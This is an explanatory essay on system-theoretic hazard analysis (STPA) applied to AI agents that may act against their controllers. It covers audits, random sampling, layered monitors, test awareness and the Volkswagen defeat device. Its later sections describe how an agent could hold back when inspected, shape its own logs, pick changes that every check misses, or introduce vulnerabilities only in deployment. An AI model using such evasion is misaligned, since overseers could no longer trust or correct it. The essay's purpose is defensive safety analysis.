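# System safety analysis and AI components that can act against their controllers

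## What is a control structure, and how does STPA find hazards in it?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the branch of safety engineering concerned with finding ways a system could cause harm, ideally before it is built. Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT, developed it with her students and colleagues. Analysts who use STPA draw the system as a control structure, which is a hierarchy of feedback loops in which controllers send commands to the processes below them and receive information back. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous and what could cause that. A controller can be a person, a team or a program, so the method covers organisations as well as machines. Leveson has applied it to industrial robots and to the regulation of medicines.

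### From broken parts to inadequate control

Older methods of hazard analysis treat an accident as a chain of events. In their handbook on STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a tank: moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. Engineers using these methods try to break the chain with stronger metal, a barrier or a spare part. They also estimate how likely each failure is and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole system. Fault tree analysis is one of these methods. It works backwards from an accident through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Combining the estimates this way requires failures to occur at random, which is roughly true of valves and wires but not of software or people.

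In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argued that engineers had confused safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its requirements specify, and it fails when it does not. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking poison into a river. Conversely, an operator who ignores a faulty procedure is unreliable but may prevent a disaster.

One of her main examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999. The lander had to cut its engines almost as soon as it touched the ground, or it might tip over, so each of its three legs carried a sensor to detect contact. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission and appointed a Special Review Board to investigate the loss. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives a false touchdown signal as the probable cause. When the legs swung out, at about 1,500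 metres, the movement made the sensors signal contact briefly. The software read each sensor a hundred times a second, took two positive readings in a row as a touchdown, and stored the result. It was set to act on touchdown data once the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres. The false result was still stored at that point, so the software shut down the engines, and the lander hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can prove this, but the board had little doubt.

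Leveson counts this as an accident in which nothing failed, since the legs behaved as expected and the software did what its requirements specified. The software did meet its own specification, but it violated a system-level requirement not to use the sensor data until the craft was near the ground. The JPL Special Review Board found that engineers had left this requirement out when they carried the system requirements over into the software specification, which the programmers then used to write and test their code. A leg test in June 1997 had revealed the false signal two weeks before a review of the code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the review. A later test might have exposed the problem, but a wiring error had disabled the sensors, and nobody repeated the test after correcting the wiring.

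A list of broken parts would contain almost none of this, which supports Leveson. But before the landing, a team of JPL specialists drew up a fault tree that included a premature touchdown signal. According to the JPL Special Review Board, they set the possibility aside because the contractor's description of the software and its testing left them with no concerns. This fits Leveson's case less well, because the team had identified the danger using the older method. They still lacked an account of how working software would cause it.

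Leveson replaces the chain of events with STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory in which losses come from inadequate control of a system. Every system has safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a well, and accidents happen when these constraints are not adequately enforced. The reason can be a broken part, but it can also be two working parts that interact badly or a manager who never hears about a problem. STPA is a procedure, based on this theory, for finding possible causes of accidents in advance.

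Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, write that in every comparison so far it found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They cite workshop presentations as evidence.

### The parts of a control loop

The smallest unit of a control structure is a single loop. The controller at the top of the loop has a process model, which is its set of beliefs about the thing it controls. A program may store these beliefs as a few values, while a person holds them as a mental picture of the situation. A control algorithm selects a command based on these beliefs. For a human controller, the algorithm consists of procedures, training and judgement. The command, or control action, goes to an actuator, which acts on the controlled process. A sensor measures what the process does and sends the measurements to the controller as feedback, which updates the process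 model.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a set of workshop slides, applies this loop to the Mars Polar Lander. False feedback that the craft had touched the ground produced a false belief that it had landed, which led to an unsafe command to shut off the engines. The control algorithm was reasonable, since a lander that has landed should stop its engines. Thomas also takes four conditions for controlling any system from the cybernetician Ross Ashby: the controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of it. The lander's software had a goal and ample power to act, but it had lost track of the craft's state.

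Real systems have layers of control loops, and one element can be the controller in one loop and the controlled process in another. An aircraft's automation commands the physical systems and monitors their condition. It also receives commands from the flight crew and sends them feedback, and the crew in turn answer to air traffic control. Control structure diagrams place each controller above what it has authority over, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. The lines represent information rather than wiring, so they include radio calls as well as signals sent by cable. A line shows only that the designers provide a channel, and the element at the far end may not obey the commands it receives.

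Beginners sometimes mistake influence for control, which requires authority. A pilot who declares an emergency causes air traffic controllers to clear a runway, but the pilot has no authority over them, so Leveson and Thomas class the declaration as feedback. They consider an element a controller if it makes purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, usually while supervising what is below it in the structure.

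### Four steps, with an aircraft brake as the example

The handbook illustrates the whole method with the Brake System Control Unit, a computer that sits between the flight crew and the wheel brakes of an airliner. Once the crew have armed its Autobrake function, the unit applies the brakes automatically after a landing or an abandoned takeoff.

In step 1, the analysts identify the losses that the people involved cannot accept. In the aircraft example, the first is death or injury. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss if conditions around it were bad enough. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, and a more specific version is that it decelerates too little on landing. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, such as that the aircraft must slow at a certain rate within a certain time of landing. Listing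 "brake failure" as a hazard would be a mistake because it is a cause, and analysts who start from one cause tend to overlook the others.

In step 2, the analysts draw the control structure, with the crew at the top, the brake controller below them and the wheel brakes at the bottom. They give each element its responsibilities and work out what information it needs to meet them. Autobrake has to start braking on landing, so it must track whether the aircraft has landed, using feedback such as a signal from switches that detect weight on the wheels. The crew have to switch the brake controller off if it malfunctions, so they need a fault indication. Drawing the structure can already expose gaps, such as a controller that must make a decision without enough information to make it well.

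**Step 3** is to identify unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in some context. This can happen in four ways, which the table applies to Autobrake's only command, "brake".

| How the command is unsafe | Example from the brake controller | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll, although the crew have armed it | Too little deceleration on landing |
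| Given | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff | Deceleration after the speed at which the crew are committed to taking off |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Autobrake starts braking too long after touchdown | Too little deceleration on landing |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | Too little deceleration on landing |

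Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete. They also cover subtler cases. For example, braking too weakly, or harder on one side than the other, counts as giving an unsafe command.

Each entry must include the context that makes the control action dangerous. Braking is the unit's normal function, and it is dangerous here only because it happens "during a normal takeoff". The context must describe the true state of the aircraft, not what the controller believes, because beliefs are causes, which analysts examine in the next step. Analysts also may not delete an entry because a safeguard exists. The crew can brake by hand if Autobrake does nothing, but STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the crew react too late. Analysts can invert each entry to get a rule for the controller, such as "Autobrake must brake during the landing roll when armed".

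**Step 4** identifies loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about or how a correct command could go wrong before it reaches the process. The second kind is often mechanical. For example, the unit commands braking, but a leak has drained the hydraulic pressure, or an earlier command has put the brakes into a mode that bypasses the unit.

Analysts build scenarios of the first kind by working backwards from the command to the controller's process model, and then to the feedback behind that model. In the first row of the table, the aircraft is rolling down the runway after landing and the crew have armed Autobrake, but it does not brake. The cause could be that its process model still has the aircraft in the air because no touchdown signal has reached it. The signal might not arrive if the runway is wet, because the tyres skim over the water and the wheels turn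 too slowly for their speed to indicate a landing. The aircraft then decelerates too little, which is the hazard from the first step.

No part breaks in that sequence. The Mars Polar Lander's error was nearly the reverse, because its software treated a falling craft as though it were on the ground. A faulty sensor could produce the same false belief in the brake controller, as could a crosswind landing that leaves the switches in disagreement, or a filter that delays the wheel-speed signal. Other false beliefs would also keep the brakes off. During anti-skid braking, for example, the measured wheel speed can briefly reach zero, and the controller may misread this accurate measurement as a sign that the aircraft has stopped.

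Such scenarios have occurred with other equipment. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed very softly in Moscow in 2012. Its weight-on-wheels switches did not register the landing, so the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots assumed that they had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. The control software was wrong about whether the aircraft had landed, the crew was wrong about the reversers, and the crew's error made the software's far more dangerous. Leveson and Thomas ask for whole scenarios in their handbook because an analyst who lists only broken parts, such as "switch failure", would miss how the two errors combined.

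### An AI agent in the loop

The same steps apply to an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Suppose a company lets an agent maintain its payment software. An engineer gives the agent its tasks. A separate program, the monitor, reads a log of the agent's actions and reports on them to a safety team, which can halt the agent.

The agent is a controlled process for the engineer and the safety team, and a controller of the payment software. The monitor acts as a sensor. One loss would be customers losing money, and one hazard would be the agent changing parts of the software outside its task. The safety team's "halt" command can be unsafe in all four ways. The team may not give it when the agent is making changes it should not make, or may give it too late. They may also give it halfway through an update, leaving the accounts inconsistent,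 or lift it before anyone has repaired the damage.

A loss scenario for the first of these resembles the one for the brake. The monitor's report showed nothing unusual, so the team believe the agent is keeping to its task and do not halt it. The report may have come an hour late, the monitor may record the agent's commands but not their effects, or the log may consist partly of the agent's own summaries of its work.

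That last possibility doesn't arise in the runway case, because water affects an aircraft's wheels in the same way whether or not a computer is about to act on the wheel speed. An agent that can predict the monitor and the safety team might behave differently when it expects them to notice. In this example, the agent also writes some of the feedback.

The word "control" means different things in STPA and in AI control, a branch of AI safety research. In STPA, it means any way of keeping a process within safe limits, from an interlock to a government regulation. In AI control, it means safeguards that hold even if the AI model is trying to defeat them. The question is whether a control structure is still a sound model of a system when a component can predict its controllers, behave differently when they are watching, or shape the feedback they rely on.

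## What does STPA assume about how components behave?

STPA allows for disobedience, false feedback and deliberate attack, but in the standard examples the attacker is never one of the system's own components. The common claim that STPA treats components as unsafe but never as hostile is therefore only partly right. If it were entirely right, analysts could not use STPA on a component that works against its controllers.

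### Disobedience and false feedback

Leveson and Thomas write that a control structure "does not assume obedience". An arrow from air traffic control to a flight crew does not mean that the controllers will send the right instructions, that the radio will work or that the pilots will comply. Feedback may also be false or never arrive. Obedience is not always desirable, because a pilot may have to disregard an instruction to keep the flight safe.

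In step 4, this caution leads analysts to ask how the controlled process responds to commands. The process may receive a command and not respond, or respond in the wrong way. It may also act as though it had received a command that nobody sent. Suppose the engineer tells the AI agent that maintains payment software to leave the customer records alone, and the agent changes them anyway. Analysts can record this as a scenario before they know whether the agent misread the instruction, lost track of it or disregarded it.

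The worst-case rule also helps, because it keeps "The safety team does not halt the agent" on the list of unsafe control actions even if the agent has behaved well for a year. In the handbook's examples, however, the worst case consists of conditions around a command, such as a tailwind, a slow crew or a backup that does not work. The rule stops analysts from crossing dangers out, but they still have to work out for themselves in step 4 what a component's most damaging behaviour would be.

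### Where an adversary enters

Leveson and Thomas bring security into step 4 by adding one question at each point of the control loop. Analysts ask whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw in the control algorithm, and whether an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read commands and feedback.

In the brake example, an adversary might fake a low wheel speed, so that the controller's process model still shows the aircraft in the air. The adversary might also delay the wheel-speed signal by flooding the channel, cut power to the sensors, or block the "brake" command on its way to the brakes. Most of these attacks cause the same error in the process model as a wet runway does, so analysts can add them to an existing scenario.

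In nearly all of these cases, the adversary is outside the control loop and acts on its channels. The exception is a corrupted control algorithm, which makes the controller itself issue the harmful commands. Even then, the commands serve the purpose of whoever corrupted the algorithm, and defenders can try to keep that person out.

A hostile component would fit most naturally in the handbook's pages on the controlled process, but those pages don't seem to describe one. Leveson and Thomas list "errors or misbehaviors in the process" among the reasons a command may have no effect, but they use the same phrase for sensors and actuators, so it probably means malfunction. Here too, their adversary comes from outside. It injects a command that switches the brakes into a mode that bypasses the brake controller, and the brakes carry out the command.

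The handbook contains no example of a component that is itself the adversary, but it has no rule against one. An analyst could write "the agent receives the halt command and carries on working" under the existing headings, but nothing in the handbook prompts the analyst to ask what such an agent would do next, or what it would have done beforehand to avoid the command.

### STPA-Sec

The security questions in the handbook come from earlier work by William Young and his collaborators at MIT. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) introduced STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA. They wanted security analysts to examine how a system's structure lets it enter a vulnerable state that a threat can exploit, rather than treat threats as the immediate cause of losses.

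Analysts using STPA-Sec start from the losses they want to prevent. The first three steps are the same as for safety, and analysts consider intentional causes only at step 4. Other security analysts have often started from the attackers, asking who they are, what they want and which route they would take. Defenders seldom know these things, and there are far more possible attackers than they can prepare for. A defence designed against a sophisticated attacker may also fail against a crude one who exploits a careless procedure.

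Friendly fire illustrates the reasoning. A crew who shoot at an aircraft from their own side usually believe it belongs to the enemy. They may believe this because a signal failed to arrive or because the enemy faked one, but the belief and the command are the same in both cases. Designers who give the crew a better way to identify aircraft can prevent both kinds of loss without knowing which is more likely. Leveson (2026) still takes this view in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writing that STPA does not distinguish between intentional and unintentional causes.

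This argument works well for finding dangers but less well for choosing remedies. If designers add a second way to identify aircraft, a radio fault won't change in response, but an enemy who learns of the second method may try to fake that too. Two scenarios can share a false belief and an unsafe command but need different remedies, because only one of the causes reacts to the remedy.

Another criticism is that STPA-Sec is too close to safety engineering. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* argues that the method leaves out security problems that are not safety problems, such as data confidentiality, and gives little guidance on information security. The first claim seems too strong, because Leveson and Thomas include the leak of sensitive information among their sample losses, so analysts can cover it if they choose to. The claim about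 lack of guidance is harder to dismiss.

In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute describe a wargame that applied STPA-Sec to a swarm of drones guarding a military base. One person supervises the swarm through an AI agent, which turns the person's wishes into missions, while a computer vision model looks for intruders. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. A red team, which knew only part of the design, used a modified version of the method to plan attacks.

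Both teams listed the same four losses, though in a different order. The blue team overlooked one hazard that the red team found: a drone might become uncontrollable. The red team came up with 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least partly.

Two of the attacks tried to cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone gives no alert although an unidentified person is present. In one, intruders dressed as friendly soldiers, which failed because the defenders had planned to mark their own forces with tags that the drones could recognise. The other attack succeeded. Intruders planted ambiguous signs of activity away from their real route, and the drones would automatically leave their planned path to investigate.

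Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. Their figures support a weaker claim, since the defenders anticipated a little under half of the attacks. No team used a different method, so the exercise provides no baseline for judging whether that is a good result.

Every attack on the red team's list begins with an outsider. Two of them work through an AI model. In one, the attackers place instructions where the system will read them, and in the other they use false alarms to corrupt the model's memory. The model would then work against its operator, but only because somebody had manipulated it. The wargame follows the handbook in this respect, since attackers can deceive or take over its AI components but the components never start an attack.

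### What the completeness claim covers

The attacks that the blue team missed don't contradict the claim that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, because that claim is about the form of a command. A controller either gives a command or does not. If it gives one, the command may be wrong in that context, or it may be right but come at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time. So there is no fifth type, whatever the controller's reasons. If the payment agent sabotaged the software it maintains, its commands to that software would still fall into these four types.

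Even at this stage, analysts can miss dangerous commands, because they have to think of the contexts in which a command would be dangerous and they examine only the commands in their diagram. If the agent had access to a program that was missing from the diagram, no row of the table would cover what the agent did with it.

Loss scenarios are even more open-ended. A command can be missing for any number of reasons, and no mathematical model covers a whole system, including its people and surroundings, so analysts cannot use one to check that their list of reasons is complete. Leveson and Thomas call their own most detailed guide to causes "almost surely incomplete" and warn analysts not to use it as a checklist. They recommend involving people who know the system well, and human factors specialists wherever people are part of the loop. They consider the alternative, listing every possible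 flaw and tracing its effects, hopeless for a complex system.

STPA's structure gives some protection against missed scenarios. Analysts link each scenario to an unsafe control action, each unsafe control action to a hazard, and each hazard to a loss, so a reviewer can spot an unsafe control action that has no scenarios. But if an unsafe control action already has five scenarios, the reviewer can't tell from the structure that a sixth is missing.

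Experience with older methods also suggests that a long list of findings can be incomplete. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where an expert team carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which looks for deviations from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas supply valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Leveson presents this as a weakness of HAZOP. She also says there have been very few scientific comparisons between HAZOP and STPA, and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. This is more cautious than the handbook's claim that STPA did better in every comparison.

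### Four assumptions

The scenarios depend on what analysts think to ask, so their assumptions matter. The handbook's examples and advice rely on four assumptions about behaviour. Leveson and Thomas state two of them, with qualifications, which are that a higher level can judge a lower one and that safeguards stay as effective as they were when someone checked them. The other two are inferences from what their examples have in common.

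**The causes of bad feedback do not depend on which signals the controller uses.** This is an inference. Water on a runway, a crosswind and a slow filter all distort the brake controller's information, whether or not the controller relies on it. This makes extra feedback a dependable remedy. If wheel speed is misleading on a wet runway, designers can add a measurement that does not involve the wheels, and adding it will not cause the water to interfere with it. An adversary who spoofs signals, however, has a reason to pick the one the controller uses.

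Leveson recognises that people are different as well. In her account of the Texas City oil refinery explosion, managers did not welcome reports of safety problems and staff were under pressure not to pass them upwards, so what managers heard depended on how they were likely to react. She treats this as a matter of safety culture. The assumption therefore comes from how analysts usually treat technical components, not from the underlying theory.

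The handbook even includes technical components that model their controllers, such as cars with sensors meant to detect whether the driver is drunk or inattentive, so that the automation can adjust its behaviour. Leveson and Thomas are concerned that the car's model of the driver may be wrong. But an accurate model could be more dangerous than a wrong one if the component is strategic, meaning that its behaviour depends on how it expects its controllers to observe and respond.

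**STPA assumes that the higher level can usually judge the lower one.** Leveson and Thomas write that control typically involves "having better capability or information" to evaluate what lower levels do. Much of an STPA analysis consists of finding exceptions, such as a flight crew that has no fault indication for the brake controller.

Regulators can be in the same position. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Leveson found that the regulators, who had limited resources, used annual inspections to confirm that the company had the right written procedures, and made only a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them. More inspectors and better information would have helped.

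That kind of remedy works if the higher level can judge the lower one once it has the information. A safety team has a different problem if it reads every line of an agent's code and still cannot tell whether the code is safe. Analysts can record this problem, since the standard causes of a false belief include a controller misinterpreting correct feedback. But the usual remedies for misinterpretation, better displays and more training, may not be enough.

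**Behaviour under test represents behaviour in use.** This is also an inference, and the handbook partly contradicts it. Leveson and Thomas criticise older methods for assuming that a component acts the same on its own as within the whole system. They also describe a flight simulator whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted well in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and for longer than needed.

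The problem disappears once engineers program the missing movement. The assumption is that when a component behaves differently in a test than in use, some difference in conditions explains it, and engineers can look for that difference and remove it. The Mars Polar Lander shows why they rely on this assumption. By the JPL Special Review Board's account, its legs produced the same false touchdown signal in a ground test as they probably did above Mars. The legs could not respond to being tested. Leveson and Thomas recommend using STPA scenarios to design tests, and the results are informative for most components because those components cannot respond to being tested either.

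**A safeguard stays as effective as it was when it was last checked.** Leveson and Thomas state this assumption and tell analysts not to rely on it. Equipment degrades, operators take shortcuts or switch off safety devices, and the environment changes. At Shell's Moerdijk plant, scientists had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the reactor. Leveson recounts that the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests, although similar incidents had occurred at other Shell plants. The explosion began when the catalyst reacted with the ethylbenzene.

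The handbook recommends writing down the assumptions behind each safeguard and deciding in advance how and when to check them, and what to do if one is false. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. Its designers assumed that traffic would not exceed 24 aircraft within five nautical miles over the following 20 years, which someone can check as traffic grows. They also assumed that airlines would train pilots to follow TCAS when its instructions conflicted with an air traffic controller's. Nobody was checking whether airlines did this, and one airline had not done it for a long time before one of its aircraft collided with another over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002.

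Most of these checks look for changes that leave some trace, such as denser traffic, a new catalyst or a lapse in training. A component that learned how a safeguard works could weaken it without any such change. The TCAS list includes one assumption that comes close to this problem, which is that the other aircraft will not make an abrupt manoeuvre that thwarts the escape. Leveson and Thomas expected that new kinds of aircraft, such as drones, might one day make this assumption false.

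## What makes a component strategic, and why does that change the analysis?

A component is strategic about monitoring if, in the same situation, it acts differently depending on whether it expects its controllers to observe it. An analyst can apply this definition without deciding whether the component has intentions.

### A definition based on behaviour

Let π(a | s, m) be the probability that a component takes action a in situation s, where m indicates whether the component expects to be observed. Let π(a | s) be that probability averaged over both values of m. The two are equal for an ordinary component, because m makes no difference to its behavior, but they differ for at least one action if the component is strategic.

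Suppose the AI agent that maintains payment software is asked to fix bugs. It makes a change outside its task in 4% of cases when it expects no review, and never when it expects one. If it expects a review half the time, its average rate is 2%. A safety team that knows only the average will overestimate the danger in the work it reviews and underestimate the danger in the rest.

A component can "expect" something without having a thought. In a simple device, m can be a single stored value that changes when certain sensor readings appear. A strategic component's actions may depend both on monitoring and on what it expects its controllers to do about what they see.

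Some differences in behavior are harmless. A program may write longer logs when an engineer attaches a debugging tool, but that matters to an analyst only if it affects an unsafe control action or the feedback about one. Others have nothing to do with observation. The pilots who braked too hard in the flight simulator did so because a cue was missing.

Experimenters can test whether a component is strategic by holding the situation fixed and changing only the signs that it is being observed. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes experiments of this kind on AI agents. The monitored and unmonitored versions of each task differ only in a workspace file that gives the monitor's status, which the agent can choose whether to open. In one set of tasks, the agent sells plans to customers and can either recommend one honestly or push a more expensive one. The experimenters take the result from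 the checkout rather than from the agent's own account, because the agent controls what that account says.

Such an experiment can show that a component is strategic but can't rule it out. The experimenters control the cue, but not whether the agent expects to be monitored. An agent might never open the file, or might treat "no monitor" as a sign of a test, and so behave the same way in both versions but differently elsewhere. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) formalizes this problem with an agent that cannot see directly whether it is under evaluation or in deployment, but chooses each action based on everything it has observed so far. Any detail that is more common in one setting than the other is a clue. A capable agent could use such clues to behave differently in deployment and still pass any finite set of tests.

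### Agents, thermostats and their designers

Being strategic about monitoring is not the same as being an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. One of its examples is a mouse that usually finds cheese on the right. If someone moves the cheese to the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

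Kenton and colleagues took the underlying idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons. Under Dennett's intentional stance, an observer treats a system as pursuing a goal when doing so helps them understand its behaviour. The observer doesn't have to decide first whether the system is conscious.

The mouse is an agent by this definition even if it takes no notice of who is watching. A device with a fixed rule for detecting tests is strategic about monitoring, but it is not an agent if it would keep the same rule after the testers changed their methods. Kenton and colleagues give the similar example of a thermostat. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers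 together are an agent. They apply the same reasoning to AI systems whose policy is frozen after training, where the agent is generally the training process and not the finished policy.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out a weakness in the definition. Modellers can draw the same system with or without separate variables for the rules its parts follow, and the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in one drawing but not the other. Safety analysts therefore have reason to ask where the adaptation happens, and whether the control structure includes that place, before asking whether a component is "really" an agent.

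### The Volkswagen emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars show that a device with no mind can meet the behavioural definition. US regulators tested cars on rollers, using published sequences of speeds. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 US plea agreement, the engine software recognised these sequences and switched to a mode that met the limit for nitrogen oxides. On the road it used a mode in which the emission controls were much less effective.

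*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the road tests that revealed the discrepancy. The researchers fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on highways, in cities and in the hills. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third exceeded it only in the hills. A scan of the cars' computers had shown no faults. The researchers could not tell why the two cars did so badly, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three vehicles.

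The two high-emitting cars were models that carried Volkswagen's software. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the case eventually covered about 590,000 cars, some of which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

In STPA terms, the regulators were the controller, the car was the controlled process and the laboratory test supplied the feedback. The instruments were accurate and the regulators read them correctly, but their process model was wrong because they assumed the test result held for driving in general.

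US law similarly defines a "defeat device" by its behaviour, as a device that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving, with exceptions for accepted reasons such as protecting the engine from damage. Regulators don't have to establish intent, but they do have to consider the exceptions. Analysts who find that an AI component acts differently under observation should likewise look for an innocent explanation before they call the difference dangerous.

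People wrote the rule at Volkswagen, but selection can produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to keep replication slow, so they checked its rate during particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast except in those episodes. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that their concerns about testing apply to any AI system that behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, whatever the mechanism.

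Two of their other examples reveal a gap in the definition. Some weeds have come to resemble crops because farmers pull out the ones that look different. A simulated robot hand, trained on human judgements of whether it had grasped an object, learned to look as though it had. The weed looks the same whether or not a farmer is there, and nothing suggests that the hand would behave differently when no one was watching. Comparing monitored with unmonitored behaviour would therefore show no difference in either case, although both exploit the limits of what an observer can see.

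### What a component's own planning adds

Volkswagen's software could detect only the tests its engineers had anticipated, which did not include tests with portable instruments on a real road. When parts began to fail in customers' cars in 2012, the engineers suspected that the software was staying in test mode during ordinary driving, which strained the exhaust system. They changed it to start in road mode and to also check the angle of the steering wheel, since nobody turns the wheel on a dynamometer. A supervisor approved the new feature around April 2013, and cars already on the road received it around 2014.

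It was also the company that adapted after the road tests. When California's regulator asked about the results, employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and they offered "fixes" without mentioning the software. The software and the people who maintained it together formed the system that responded to oversight, much like the thermostat and its designers. An analyst who included only the car in the system would have left out the people, who were learning from each new question.

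A component that plans for itself can adapt while it is running. Without being retrained, it might recognise a test that its developers never anticipated, or change its plans after reading a notice about a new monitor. It might also accept a small loss now, such as finishing a task more slowly, to keep its access for later. The analyst then has to treat the component itself as the source of the adaptation and allow for changes between inspections.

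A component that can plan can also act without accomplices. Engineers at Volkswagen objected to the software in 2006, and some raised concerns again when their colleagues extended it. On 19 August 2015, an employee ignored instructions and told California's regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. If a component worked out a similar scheme by itself, there would be no reluctant colleagues to question, whether or not the component was conscious.

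### When a clean audit is no evidence

A strategic component's behaviour can change in response to an inspection or a safeguard. Safety engineers are used to random faults and worst-case conditions, which do not respond in this way. A random fault occurs at some rate whether or not anyone inspects, so engineers can estimate the rate from a sample. Adding a safeguard does not make a worst-case condition, such as a wet runway, any worse.

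An audit is much less likely to detect unsafe behaviour if the agent holds back when inspected. The payment agent makes 10,000 changes, each with a 2% chance of being unsafe if the agent does not hold back. The safety team inspects 500 at random and catches every unsafe change among them. If inspection does not affect the agent's behaviour, the chance that all 500 are safe is 0.98^500, or about 0.00004. If the agent holds back in 90% of the inspected cases where it would otherwise have acted unsafely, the unsafe rate among inspected changes falls to 0.2%, and the chance of a clean audit rises to 0.998^500, or about 0.37. If it holds back in all of those cases, a clean audit is certain.

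The last column of the table starts from even odds between this agent and one that never makes unsafe changes.

| Behaviour in inspected cases | Chance of a clean audit | Expected unsafe changes among the 9,500 uninspected | Chance that the agent is the unsafe one, after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores inspection | 0.00004 | 190 | 0.004% |
| Holds back 90% of the time | 0.37 | 190 | 27% |
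| Always holds back | 1 | 190 | 50% |

The harm outside the sample is the same in every row. If an agent holds back in 90% of the cases it expects the team to inspect, the team can still catch it with a larger sample, and inspecting 5,000 changes would restore the confidence that 500 gave for an ordinary component. If the agent always holds back when it expects inspection, a larger sample gives no better evidence, but it does reduce the harm because the agent acts safely in those cases.

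The agent can hold back selectively only if it can predict which changes the team will inspect. If the team draws its sample only after the agent has finished, and nothing about a change reveals its chance of being chosen, the first row applies again. Even then, a random sample that measures a rate well can easily miss a rare event. An agent that made one carefully chosen unsafe change among the 10,000 would have a 95% chance of passing.

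Kovařík and colleagues work out what a strategic system would do if it could not tell tests from real use. In their example, a company runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if no test reveals vulnerable code, uses it for 10,000 real tasks. The assistant gains from each vulnerability it introduces in real use and gains nothing otherwise. Its best policy is to introduce one about once every 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests and, if it passes, introduces about ten vulnerabilities. So testing catches it more often than not and limits the damage when it gets through.

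This result assumes the assistant has no clues about whether it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues also consider a version in which some tasks contain a sign that appears only in tests or only in real use. If real tasks are likely to contain a sign, the assistant can behave perfectly until it sees one, and no number of tests will catch it. If tests are more likely to contain a sign, a task without one is probably real, so the assistant does best to act against its controllers on those tasks. It can then be caught, because some tests contain no sign either. The value of more tests therefore depends on which setting is easier to recognise.

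### Two checks that each miss one case in ten

Engineers often combine imperfect safeguards. Suppose a human reviewer and an automated scanner each miss 10% of unsafe changes. If their misses are independent, 1% of unsafe changes get past both. But if both tend to miss problems in the same obscure part of the code, as many as 10% could get through, even if the agent isn't acting strategically.

A strategic agent creates a further problem even when the misses are independent. In an example with 1,000 possible unsafe changes, the reviewer would miss 100, the scanner would miss 100, and both would miss 10. An agent that makes one of the 1,000 by accident gets past both checks 1% of the time. If it knows which changes the reviewer would miss, it can choose from those 100, and 10% of its attempts will get past the scanner as well. If it also knows which changes the scanner would miss, it can choose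 one of the 10 that both would miss and succeed every time.

The 1% figure is therefore correct for accidents but can be wrong by a factor of a hundred for a component that chooses its changes. A third independent check with the same miss rate would leave about one change that gets past all three. This would let through a tenth as many accidents, but it wouldn't help against an agent that can find the remaining change, unless that change happens to be less harmful. Designers facing such an agent need to know which changes all their checks miss and how easily the agent could find them.

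### Inspection as deterrence

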